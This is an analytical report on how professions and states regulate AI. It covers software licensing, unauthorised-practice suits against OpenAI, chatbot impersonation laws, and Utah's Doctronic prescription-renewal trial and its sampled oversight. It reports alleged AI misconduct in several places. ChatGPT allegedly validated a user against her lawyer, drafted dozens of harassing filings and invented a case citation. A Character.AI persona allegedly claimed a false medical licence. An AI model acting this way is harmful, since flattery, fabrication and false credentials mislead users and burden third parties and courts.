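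The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. Its code puts public safety first, and engineers whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The society's ethics board publishes opinions on anonymised situations. In Case 24-02, an engineer used AI to draft a report and prepare design documents. The engineer checked the report carefully but reviewed the designs only quickly, and they lacked safety features that local rules required. The board found that the engineer had failed to stay in "responsible charge" of the designs and had put a client's confidential information into the tool without permission. It did not object to the use of AI itself, and it found no duty to tell the client about it unless the contract required it. The reasoning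 is close to that of the American Bar Association's opinion, and both opinions apply to professionals who use AI rather than to those who build it.

The penalties are mild. The ACM and BCS can expel a member, and BCS can also take away the title of Chartered IT Professional. NSPE can end a membership, but only a state licensing board can revoke an engineer's licence. There is no publicly known case of any of the three societies disciplining a member for building or releasing an AI system. A member expelled from the ACM or BCS could keep the same job, because the job does not require membership.

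### Why most software developers need no licence

American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer normally has to approve the plans for a bridge or a public building. Texas extended licensing to software engineers in 1998, which started an argument between the two main computing societies. The IEEE Computer Society worked on defining what a software engineer should know, at first with the ACM. But the ACM's council came out against licensing in 1999, and the ACM left the joint effort in 2000 because the work had become too closely tied to licensing.

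The ACM objected to licensing mainly because nobody yet knew how to guarantee reliable software, so a licence would give the public false assurance. It also thought that a system designed for civil engineers would test programmers on the wrong subjects and exclude some of the best. The concern about false assurance was serious, and it applies with more force to frontier AI, where even the leading developers lack dependable methods for making a model safe. It is a weaker argument against having any professional discipline, because a board can punish someone for skipping tests or hiding a known defect without a complete theory of reliable software.

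Other engineering bodies went ahead with a Professional Engineer (P.E.) exam in software. Ten state boards wrote in support of it, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board among its developers. The exam opened in 2013 and drew 81 candidates in its first five sittings, an average of about 16. Only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it discontinued this one after April 2019.

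Demand was most likely low because few software engineers needed the licence. Structural engineers need a licence to approve plans, but a programmer could pass the exam without gaining the right to do anything new. The exam's failure is therefore little evidence about whether licensing software engineers would protect the public.

Even a state that treated software as engineering would probably not require most AI developers to be licensed, because of the industrial exemption. Many states excuse a manufacturer's employees from licensing when they work on the company's products. Someone who designs brakes for a car maker can therefore work without a licence, although a consultant who offers engineering services to the public may need one. The usual justification is that the manufacturer is liable for its products and, in some industries, must satisfy a federal regulator. NSPE has long opposed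 the exemption. It could also cover the staff who train models at OpenAI or Anthropic, since they too work on their employer's products.

Legislatures can remove exemptions, and they are more likely to do so after a disaster. In September 2018, faulty plans for work on gas mains in Massachusetts led to dangerously high pressure in the pipes, causing fires and explosions in three communities that killed one person. State law had excused the utility from having a licensed engineer approve the plans. Federal investigators criticised that exemption, which is similar to the industrial exemption, and Massachusetts abolished it before the end of the year.

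Canada has tried to regulate software engineers more directly. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) reports that every province and territory reserved the title "software engineer", but each regulated the work itself in its own way. Engineers Canada, which represents the regulators, has found the work hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. Reserving the title offers very little protection if employers can give the same job another name. In 2023 an Alberta court refused to stop the software company Jobber from using the engineering title, and the province then changed its law to let people in software use it without a licence.

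Other countries have similar gaps. NiFhaolain and colleagues found that Ireland regulates 229 professions and requires 69 of them to carry insurance against professional mistakes. The 69 include surgeons and letting agents, but people who write AI software do not have to register individually. They propose a new licensed profession whose members would approve certain AI systems.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

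A contract is the simplest way to make a standard binding. A hospital could require the vendor of a diagnostic tool to follow IEEE 7000 and hand over the Value Register, and could sue if the vendor didn't. Governments can do this on a larger scale because they buy so much. Since the 1990s, American law has directed federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. A city could require a CertifAIEd mark on any AI it buys, but so few products are certified that it might get no bids.

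Courts can give a standard legal force even if the defendant never agreed to follow it. American judges commonly admit industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, much as they may use the radiologists' guidelines. A company can't necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors also ignored the standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. It was easy to see how a radio would have helped, whereas a person harmed by an AI product would find it harder to prove that a better values exercise two years earlier would have prevented the harm.

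The most direct method is for legislatures to require a standard by law, as they did with boilers. According to a headline in IEEE SA's *Press Releases*, IEEE's work on age-appropriate design led to a regulation in Indonesia, which adopted rules on protecting children online in 2025. A softer approach is to reward companies that follow a standard. Texas's AI law, in force from January 2026, gave companies a defence if they substantially complied with the risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency) or another recognised framework.

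*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) contrasts the binding duties in the European Union's AI Act with IEEE 7000, which it describes as rich in design guidance but perhaps too weak for large-scale risks because nobody can enforce it. The contrast is fair for now, but the Act relies on voluntary standards for much of its technical detail. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, so following IEEE 7000 doesn't earn that presumption.

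Frontier developers have so far shown more interest in standards from outside the professions. Neither of the two documented CertifAIEd marks belongs to a frontier developer. The closest link is LG AI Research, a Korean company that trains its own large models. According to IEEE SA's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities*, it qualified in 2024 as a CertifAIEd assessor, a role that involves judging AI systems but does not certify its own.

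Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the company has processes for identifying and handling risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Later that year Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on severe risks from the most capable models. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Signing was voluntary, but the AI Act already imposed the underlying duties, and the code gave developers a recognised way to show compliance.

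## Work reserved for licensed people

Companies can write software and train models without a licence, but they may need one for the work the finished product does. If a chatbot tells a user how to fight a lawsuit or which drug to take, its developer may be committing unauthorised practice. The ban on unauthorised practice is the only professional power that applies directly to AI companies, because it covers people outside the profession. How much it restrains these companies depends on whether anybody sues and on where courts draw the line between advice and information, which anyone may publish.

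### When information becomes advice

Illinois defines legal practice very broadly. The insurer Nippon Life (2026), in its complaint against OpenAI, quotes the state's supreme court, whose definition includes preparing court papers, drafting legal documents of all kinds and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Definitions differ in other states. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis remarks that the practice of law often simply means what lawyers do, a definition that gives little help in deciding whether software is practicing law.

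Medical definitions are more concrete. California's definition covers anyone who, without a licence, diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a physical or mental condition, or advertises that they do.

People without a licence can still publish general information. As Bloomberg Government recounts, a court convicted a non-lawyer in 1967 for publishing a best-selling guide to estate planning, but an appeals court overturned the conviction on free-speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court cleared LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents for a fee, because the site only helped customers complete forms with their own answers.

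A chatbot can go further than a book or a form because it can apply the rules to the user's own facts. Here are three possible answers to the same question, in law and in medicine:

| | "Can I reopen the case I settled?" | "Why do my blood-pressure tablets make me dizzy?" |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Courts reopen cases on a few grounds, such as fraud or new evidence. | Some of these drugs cause dizziness, and stopping them suddenly can be dangerous. |
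| Individual advice | Your lawyer pressured you to sign, so you should ask the court to reopen the case. | Your readings are low, so you should halve your dose. |
| Doing the work | Here is the motion, ready for you to sign and file. | Your pharmacy now has a prescription for the lower dose. |

Anyone could publish the general information, but an unlicensed person who gave a particular client or patient either of the other answers would probably be practising law or medicine in most states.

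The same model can produce all three answers, and a user may get the second or third just by pasting in a letter or a list of blood-pressure readings. Limiting chatbots to general information would remove much of what makes them more useful than a search engine. But without any limit on individual advice, a company could use software for work it could not lawfully hire an unlicensed person to do.

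### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The most closely watched American case on this question began on 4 March 2026, when Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. The account below is based on Nippon's allegations, except where a court has ruled.

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits under her employer's insurance policy with Nippon until the insurer stopped them in November 2021. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. In return for a payment, she gave up all further claims over the policy and agreed to end the case permanently.

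A year later, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the chatbot answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. In it, she argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known all the terms.

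A judge rejected the motion in February 2025, writing that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that lawsuit. According to Nippon, after her first motion she filed 21 more and a subpoena in the old case, and 44 motions and similar requests in the new one, all with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, it produced a summary with the same invented citation.

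Nippon makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew about the settlement, because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT, and induced her to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI helped Dela Torre file court papers whose real purpose was to harass Nippon.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages, which OpenAI could afford. Nippon also requests a court order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois, which would be a bigger threat to the company. If the order covered everything in the state's definition of practising law, ChatGPT would have to stop drafting legal documents for people there.

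In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that the chatbot isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments.

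Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for denying that ChatGPT practises law while praising it in the same filings for widening access to justice. The two positions may be consistent, since a law library also helps people without practising law. But it is hard to accept that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge when it can choose a legal ground for reopening a case and write the motion. Nippon also points out that ChatGPT has passed the bar exam.

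Whether ChatGPT is a person may not matter much, because Nippon is suing OpenAI, and the Illinois statute covers people who offer legal services "either directly or indirectly". Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. He also notes that Illinois has a separate 1917 law against corporations providing legal services. This law seems to fit OpenAI better, but Nippon did not use it.

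Nippon's other two claims look weaker because they depend on what OpenAI knew or intended. Before she consulted ChatGPT, Dela Torre had told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, so it will be hard to show that the chatbot induced her to do it. Nippon's argument that she could not have filed so many papers without ChatGPT is stronger. Kaitlyn Stone, who co-chairs a law firm's AI group, also objects in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* that ChatGPT produced nothing until Dela Torre typed a request.

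To show intent, Nippon has cited OpenAI's own report on a swarm of AI agents that broke into another company's systems. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon argues contradicts its description of ChatGPT as software that predicts words. The report may weaken OpenAI's general claims about what its models can do, but it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew about Dela Torre's settlement.

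The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and there has been no reported ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

### Who can bring a case?

No bar is a party to the lawsuit, although bars have the most obvious interest in who practises law. The law against unlicensed practice was written mainly to protect clients. Kalish cites an 1841 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court said that the law protected litigants against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Here the litigant is Dela Torre, and the company suing, Nippon, is her opponent. Nippon has suffered a real loss if its account is right, but an insurer's wish to be rid of a persistent opponent is different from a client's interest in good advice.

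Each state decides who may enforce its ban on unlicensed practice. Attorneys general, prosecutors and state bars often can, and some states also let private parties sue. The Illinois statute treats violations as contempt of court and allows damages, court orders and a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Medical boards mostly have power over doctors, so to stop someone without a license they usually have to go to court or refer the matter to a prosecutor.

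A professional body has won a ban on legal software before, but the ban did not last. In the late 1990s, the Texas committee that polices unauthorised legal practice, whose members are appointed by the state's supreme court, sued the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare wills, leases and other documents. A federal court banned its sale in Texas in 1999. Within months, the legislature changed the law so that software does not count as practising law if it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban. A bar that sued OpenAI today could also win in court and then lose in the legislature, particularly if voters had come to rely on ChatGPT for help they could not otherwise afford.

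Patients and their families have also started to sue. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence and discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a similar claim from the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

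These plaintiffs' claims are closer than Nippon's to the purpose of licensing laws, because they allege harm to the person who received the advice. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the advice caused the harm, which may be difficult if the patient had other reasons for delaying treatment or changing a dose.

State governments can also sue AI companies without relying on licensing law. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the Texas attorney general has sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over a chatbot that allegedly often gives harmful advice. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT practised a profession, but the professions also have no role in the case unless the state calls doctors or lawyers as expert witnesses.

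### OpenAI's new terms

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The policy governs how people may use ChatGPT, and OpenAI said that it had not changed how the model behaved. Some lawyers celebrated the change as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Government found that it still gave legal advice and drafted contracts on request. A change to the model would have been easy to notice, because ChatGPT would have continued to explain the law in general but declined to apply it to a user's case.

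Nippon argues that the new policy shows OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal help and could have forbidden it sooner. In The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), lawyers at Epstein Becker Green describe the policy as a disclaimer that OpenAI adopted instead of building safeguards into the system. Bloomberg Government describes the update as mostly a change in wording, which complicates Nippon's argument.

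The terms may protect OpenAI better against its own users than against Nippon, which never agreed to them. Davis notes that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give advice, which OpenAI disclaims in its terms. Oliver Roberts, who co-leads a law firm's AI practice, thinks OpenAI might even be able to countersue a user for breaking the terms. That would be harsh on someone who asked the product a legal question and got a confident answer. A company has a weak claim that it does not offer a service if it keeps supplying that service while forbidding customers to use it.

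### Chatbots that pose as doctors or therapists

Some state legislatures have banned chatbots from posing as professionals, which avoids the question of what counts as advice. These bans are easier to enforce because an investigator can prove the offence with a screenshot.

| Law | What it forbids | How the state enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025 | Presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 |
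| Illinois's therapy law, in force since August 2025 | Offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation, from the state's licensing department |
| California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Words or design features that imply a licensed person is providing health care | Health licensing boards, which can seek a court order |

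The California law matters most for professional oversight because it explicitly gives licensing boards authority over the companies that develop and deploy AI. The boards otherwise deal mainly with the people they license. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, helped give the boards this authority by co-sponsoring the bill. It is a voluntary association and has no such authority itself.

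AB 489 is also easy to satisfy. A company can remove the word "doctor" and the picture of a white coat without changing the chatbot's answers. Winters says that ChatGPT's advice harmed him, and a ban on false titles would not have changed that advice.

Illinois's law goes further because it covers the practice of therapy as well as the professional title. A therapist may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients in therapy. A therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. This is reasonable for books, but it may also let general-purpose chatbots continue much as before. The company behind Ash, an app built for therapy, stopped serving people in Illinois and complained to users there that the law had banned the app while leaving general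 chatbots alone. If people who would have used Ash now take their problems to a general chatbot, they are using a product that wasn't designed for therapy and still aren't seeing a therapist.

Several states have acted against Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to fictional characters. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under consumer protection law, mainly over harm to children.

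Pennsylvania's lawsuit, filed in May 2026, relies on medical licensing law. A state investigator had talked to a character described as a psychiatrist. According to the state, the character claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false licence number. Character.AI says that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers saying so. The disclaimers are a reasonable defence for most role-play, where users already know the character is invented, but they're less convincing when a distressed user asks whether the character is really licensed and it says yes.

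### Garfield.Law

Regulators can also allow AI to do reserved work, subject to conditions. In May 2025 the English solicitors' regulator, the SRA, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides legal services mainly through AI. A former commercial litigator and a physicist founded the firm to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software can send a reminder letter for as little as £2, prepare the court claim and produce documents for a trial.

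The SRA set or accepted several safeguards before authorising the firm. The client must approve each step. The software may not propose case law, because the SRA considered invented cases a high risk. The firm must carry insurance like any other, and named solicitors are responsible for what the system produces. The SRA therefore licensed a firm with human lawyers rather than an AI model.

English law also leaves more room for AI than most American states do. It reserves only six kinds of legal work, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice, so a chatbot can lawfully explain a contract to an English user. Garfield needed authorisation because it conducts litigation. This narrower monopoly makes it easier to tell which products need permission, but gives people less protection against bad advice.

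Garfield recovers unpaid invoices, a task that suits automation because the sums are small and most claims raise similar questions. Its authorisation doesn't show that a regulator could safely approve AI for custody disputes or criminal defence. The authorisation also depends on the firm's solicitors checking enough of the work to notice errors, which will become harder if the firm takes on many thousands of claims.

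### Bills to license AI in medicine

Some American proposals would let AI practise medicine without a doctor deciding each case. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the federal drug regulator had approved the technology. Utah has already allowed limited trials of AI prescribing.

The most detailed proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale. It would create a new kind of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company that runs the AI would hold the licence, so the state could suspend or revoke it as it does a doctor's. The company would need a physician as medical director and insurance equivalent to malpractice cover. It could start with a two-year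 provisional licence in a regulatory sandbox, and the state would have to decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application.

Under the bill, a company would always need a licence for AI that diagnoses or treats people without human supervision. "Advisory" AI, which suggests a diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to the user, would need one only for critical or urgent conditions. An unlicensed chatbot could therefore suggest a new treatment to someone with diabetes, as long as that person decided whether to follow it. This would leave much of the individual advice that people already get from chatbots unlicensed.

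The Cicero Institute's earlier version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, put an independent 11-member board in charge, separate from the state medical board. The board reserved only one seat for a physician, with the others going to members including a nurse, a pharmacist, a psychologist, a hospital representative and an ethicist. According to the institute's summary, any rule restricting what AI may do or limiting market entry would need a two-thirds vote. That means eight members would have to support it, so four could block it. The institute defends this as a guard against doctors who would restrict AI to protect their income.

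The two-thirds vote creates its own problem, because acting on evidence that a system is dangerous would require support from more members than an ordinary decision would. Neither version makes the board very independent of the governor, who could dismiss any member at any time without giving a reason.

The August 2026 version has a smaller board of nine members, four of them licensed health professionals. This board only advises the head of the state's licensing division, who writes the rules and makes the final licensing decisions. The institute's summary still describes the two-thirds vote, but a vote by an advisory board would matter much less. Lawmakers in Iowa have taken up the institute's proposal, as has the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates conservative model bills among state legislators.

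Clinical AI with a state licence could still be regulated as a medical device under federal law. The bill describes clinical AI as a professional service instead of a device, which would place it under state law. But federal law determines what counts as a device, and a state cannot remove a product from federal control by relabelling it.

The AMA takes the opposite position in its policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. The policy doesn't bind legislatures, and it doesn't directly address the Cicero proposal, which would create a separate licence for companies and leave the physician's licence unchanged. The harder question for the AMA is whether any company should be able to offer medical care without a doctor making the decision.

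### Access and accountability

One argument for letting AI do reserved work is that many people have no professional to turn to. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who faces eviction next week can usually turn only to an internet search if ChatGPT is unavailable, or has no help at all, so it is unfair to compare ChatGPT with a good lawyer. A rule that blocks imperfect help to protect such tenants makes them worse off.

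The same is true of a patient who must wait months for a specialist. The Cicero Institute argues that shortages and waiting times are already harming patients, so a regulator who delays a useful product chooses to let that harm continue. It adds that people will use AI for their health whatever the law says, and that a licensed service with insurance and reporting duties would be safer than an unregulated app. The argument is even stronger in law, where use is already widespread. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. A ban would be hard to enforce against those people, who are entitled to write their own papers with whatever help they can find.

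The first argument for keeping the restrictions is that licensed people have more to lose if they do bad work. A lawyer who gives reckless advice can lose their career, and the client can sue for malpractice. Lawyers must also keep their clients' secrets, and they have duties to people who are not their clients. For example, conduct rules forbid them to file baseless claims, even if the client wants to. Dela Torre's lawyer gave her advice she did not want, and the judge later agreed with him. If Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT gave her the answer she wanted and then helped her act on it.

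Without a licensed adviser, bad advice from software harms people who had no part in choosing it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI makes companies more likely to have to defend themselves against frivolous or defective lawsuits. Courts must also read the filings. Users are unlikely to catch mistakes themselves, because people who need expert help usually can't judge it, which is the reason Arrow gave for licensing doctors. Terms that make users responsible therefore put the risk on the people least able to see it. An incompetent lawyer may harm dozens of clients before a bar intervenes, but a flawed update to a popular chatbot can reach millions of people on the day it is released.

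Both arguments are strong, but they support different rules. The argument from access is a good reason not to ban chatbots from explaining the law or helping someone draft a letter, where people can often correct mistakes. It is a much weaker reason to let a company sell advice without accepting responsibility for it. The argument from accountability is strongest where an error can do serious harm before anyone notices, as with a prescription. It does not justify reserving the work for humans, since a company can also carry insurance, keep records and lose a licence.

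Dela Torre's case is a poor test of the argument from access, because she had a lawyer and his advice was correct. A better study would follow similar people without lawyers, some using AI and some not. It would measure how many kept their homes or recovered money they were owed, and how much they cost their opponents and the courts. A regulator could ask for that evidence before allowing a service to expand.

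Compulsory insurance could supply some of it sooner, since an insurer has to estimate how often a product fails before setting a price. The Cicero bill requires such insurance, but it also caps what sandbox companies must pay for harm such as pain and suffering. That cap would lower the price of the insurance and make it a less accurate measure of how much harm the AI does.

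## Professional boards and state agencies compared

Utah has let AI do medical work reserved for licensed professionals without creating a new kind of licence for it. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic was renewing prescriptions for Utah residents, under an agreement that the state would not enforce some of its licensing rules. Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial to stop, and the state refused the next day. The contract, the letters and the board's minutes are public, so this disagreement between a professional board and a government agency over the product is unusually well documented.

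### The agreement with Doctronic

The Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax state rules for companies that want to test AI. This regulatory sandbox covers any industry. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that normally enforces a rule must also sign before the rule is waived. For medicine, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

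The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. It allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed practitioner has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances.

The company has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain about it. Each month it must report how many renewals the AI approved and refused, and how often reviewing doctors agreed with its decisions. It must also report any harm to patients that it learns about. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

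In return, the licensing division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also made a less noticed promise not to enforce its professional conduct rules against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, as long as that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The AI office now reassures the public that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name and that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". These assurances are hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, because a named doctor who faces no discipline for relying on the AI has less reason to check it.

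Doctronic argued in its proposal that refills are a good place to start because they are routine. Clinicians often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, and all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Patients who run out of a drug they need can become seriously ill. The company's evidence that its AI could do the job was weaker. In its own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care usually involves new complaints, while a refill depends on whether a drug the patient has taken for months or years is still right for them.

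### Three phases of review

The trial has three phases, which the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes:

1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards.
3. Doctors review only a random sample.

Healthesystems reports that phase one originally covered the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. The state now requires each group of drugs to reach 250 renewals of its own before moving to phase two, and the AI office must approve the move. In every phase, pharmacists can refer a renewal to one of the company's doctors.

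Each phase gives the AI more freedom and makes rare mistakes harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions in phase three and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them, and that doctors review a random 5%. The 500 renewals they review would contain, on average, 2.5 of the AI's 50 serious errors. There is about an 8% chance (0.95^50) that they would contain none.

That calculation assumes the doctors recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only half, the chance of a clean report rises to about 28%. A report that lists errors can also mislead. If the doctors find two serious errors in a sample of 500, the 95% confidence interval for the whole 10,000 runs from about 5 to about 140.

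Sampling is much better at detecting a general decline. If a bad update caused errors in 5% of renewals, the same sample would contain about 25 errors, enough to make the problem obvious. But sampling can't protect the patients outside the sample. In the first example, about 47 people would have the wrong prescription without any doctor knowing. Doctors would find the other two or three errors, but only after the pharmacy had the prescription.

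Phase one has a milder version of the same weakness. If the AI made serious errors in 0.5% of renewals, a group of drugs would still get through its 250 renewals without one about 29% of the time. The AI could therefore complete phase one without a serious error and still have an error rate that would harm many people once it was handling thousands of renewals. It would make more sense to keep reviewing every renewal of the drugs for which a mistake is most dangerous, and to sample only the rest.

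### The board's letter and the state's refusal

The chair of the medical licensing board learned of the trial from news reports, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The state announced the trial on 6 January, but Deseret News (2026) reports that the system had been live since December, and officials had signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the announcement, which gave them plenty of time to tell the board.

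Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, explained the trial at the Utah Medical Board's meeting on 19 March. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list only six of the 14 members as present. On 20 April, 11 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eight were doctors and three were physician assistants, who can also prescribe. One doctor and the two public members did not sign.

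In the letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a clinical decision because it is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing a prescription without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. The members also objected that nobody had consulted them, and wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients.

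Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the licensing division, replied for the state on 21 April. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs before each renewal. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the result. They also saw no need to suspend the trial, which was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal.

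The board compared the AI with a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, but many refills get no such attention. A fair comparison would also include patients who go without a drug because they cannot get an appointment. The state was right that phase one posed little extra risk, provided the reviewing doctors were paying attention. But this did not address the board's reasonable concern about later phases, in which the AI would act before a doctor reviewed its decision.

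The state correctly added that the board "serves in an advisory capacity", which explains most of what happened. Utah's licensing power belongs to the division, which the board advises. Steinagel, an official with authority over medical practice, had a veto over the trial but had already signed the agreement. In the dispute between doctors and technology officials, the state's own licensing regulator had therefore sided with the technology officials.

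In a footnote to their reply, the officials also rebuked the board over procedure, pointing out that a public body must deliberate in open meetings and may issue letters of this kind only from those meetings. The board dealt with this on 21 May, 135 days after the trial became public, by voting to ratify the letter. The Utah Medical Board's minutes record the vote as unanimous, although both public members attended and explained why they had not signed.

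### What the board gained

In May Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, wrote to the AI office in support of a suspension. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. The college also criticised the trial's main measure, the rate of agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors. A high rate does not by itself show that the AI is safe, since the AI may still miss the unusual patient whose condition has changed.

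The AI office's early results were mostly reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, added that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the AI tended to be too cautious.

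It makes sense to judge the AI's agreement with doctors against how often doctors agree with each other, because no system can match them all when they differ. But this doesn't answer the college's objection, because a good overall rate can still hide a dangerous mistake, as it can in the radiologists' registry. Too much caution also harms patients when it leaves them without a drug they need.

The state never suspended the trial as the board had asked, but it changed the trial after the board's letter. It arranged for a third party to check the company's data, strengthened the rules on medical records and continuity of care, and had the company clarify its terms on liability. It eventually removed two drugs from the approved list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches that can cause dependence, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself trigger dangerous rhythms. The documents don't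 show which of these changes the board caused, but in May Boyd described them to the board as changes his office had made since the board raised its concerns.

The board's larger gain was a role in later decisions. On 18 June it held a special meeting on AI with outside academics, the Utah Medical Association and representatives of the national federation of medical boards. The chair asked whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group with the AI office. According to the Utah Medical Board's minutes, board member James Sutton complained that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The working group went ahead, and by September it was a regular item on the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026).

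The AI office now takes new clinical proposals to this working group before approving them. The group gives feedback but has no veto. Applicants must also pass review by independent clinicians and, for new proposals, by outside technical evaluators. The office had about 40 new proposals waiting in June.

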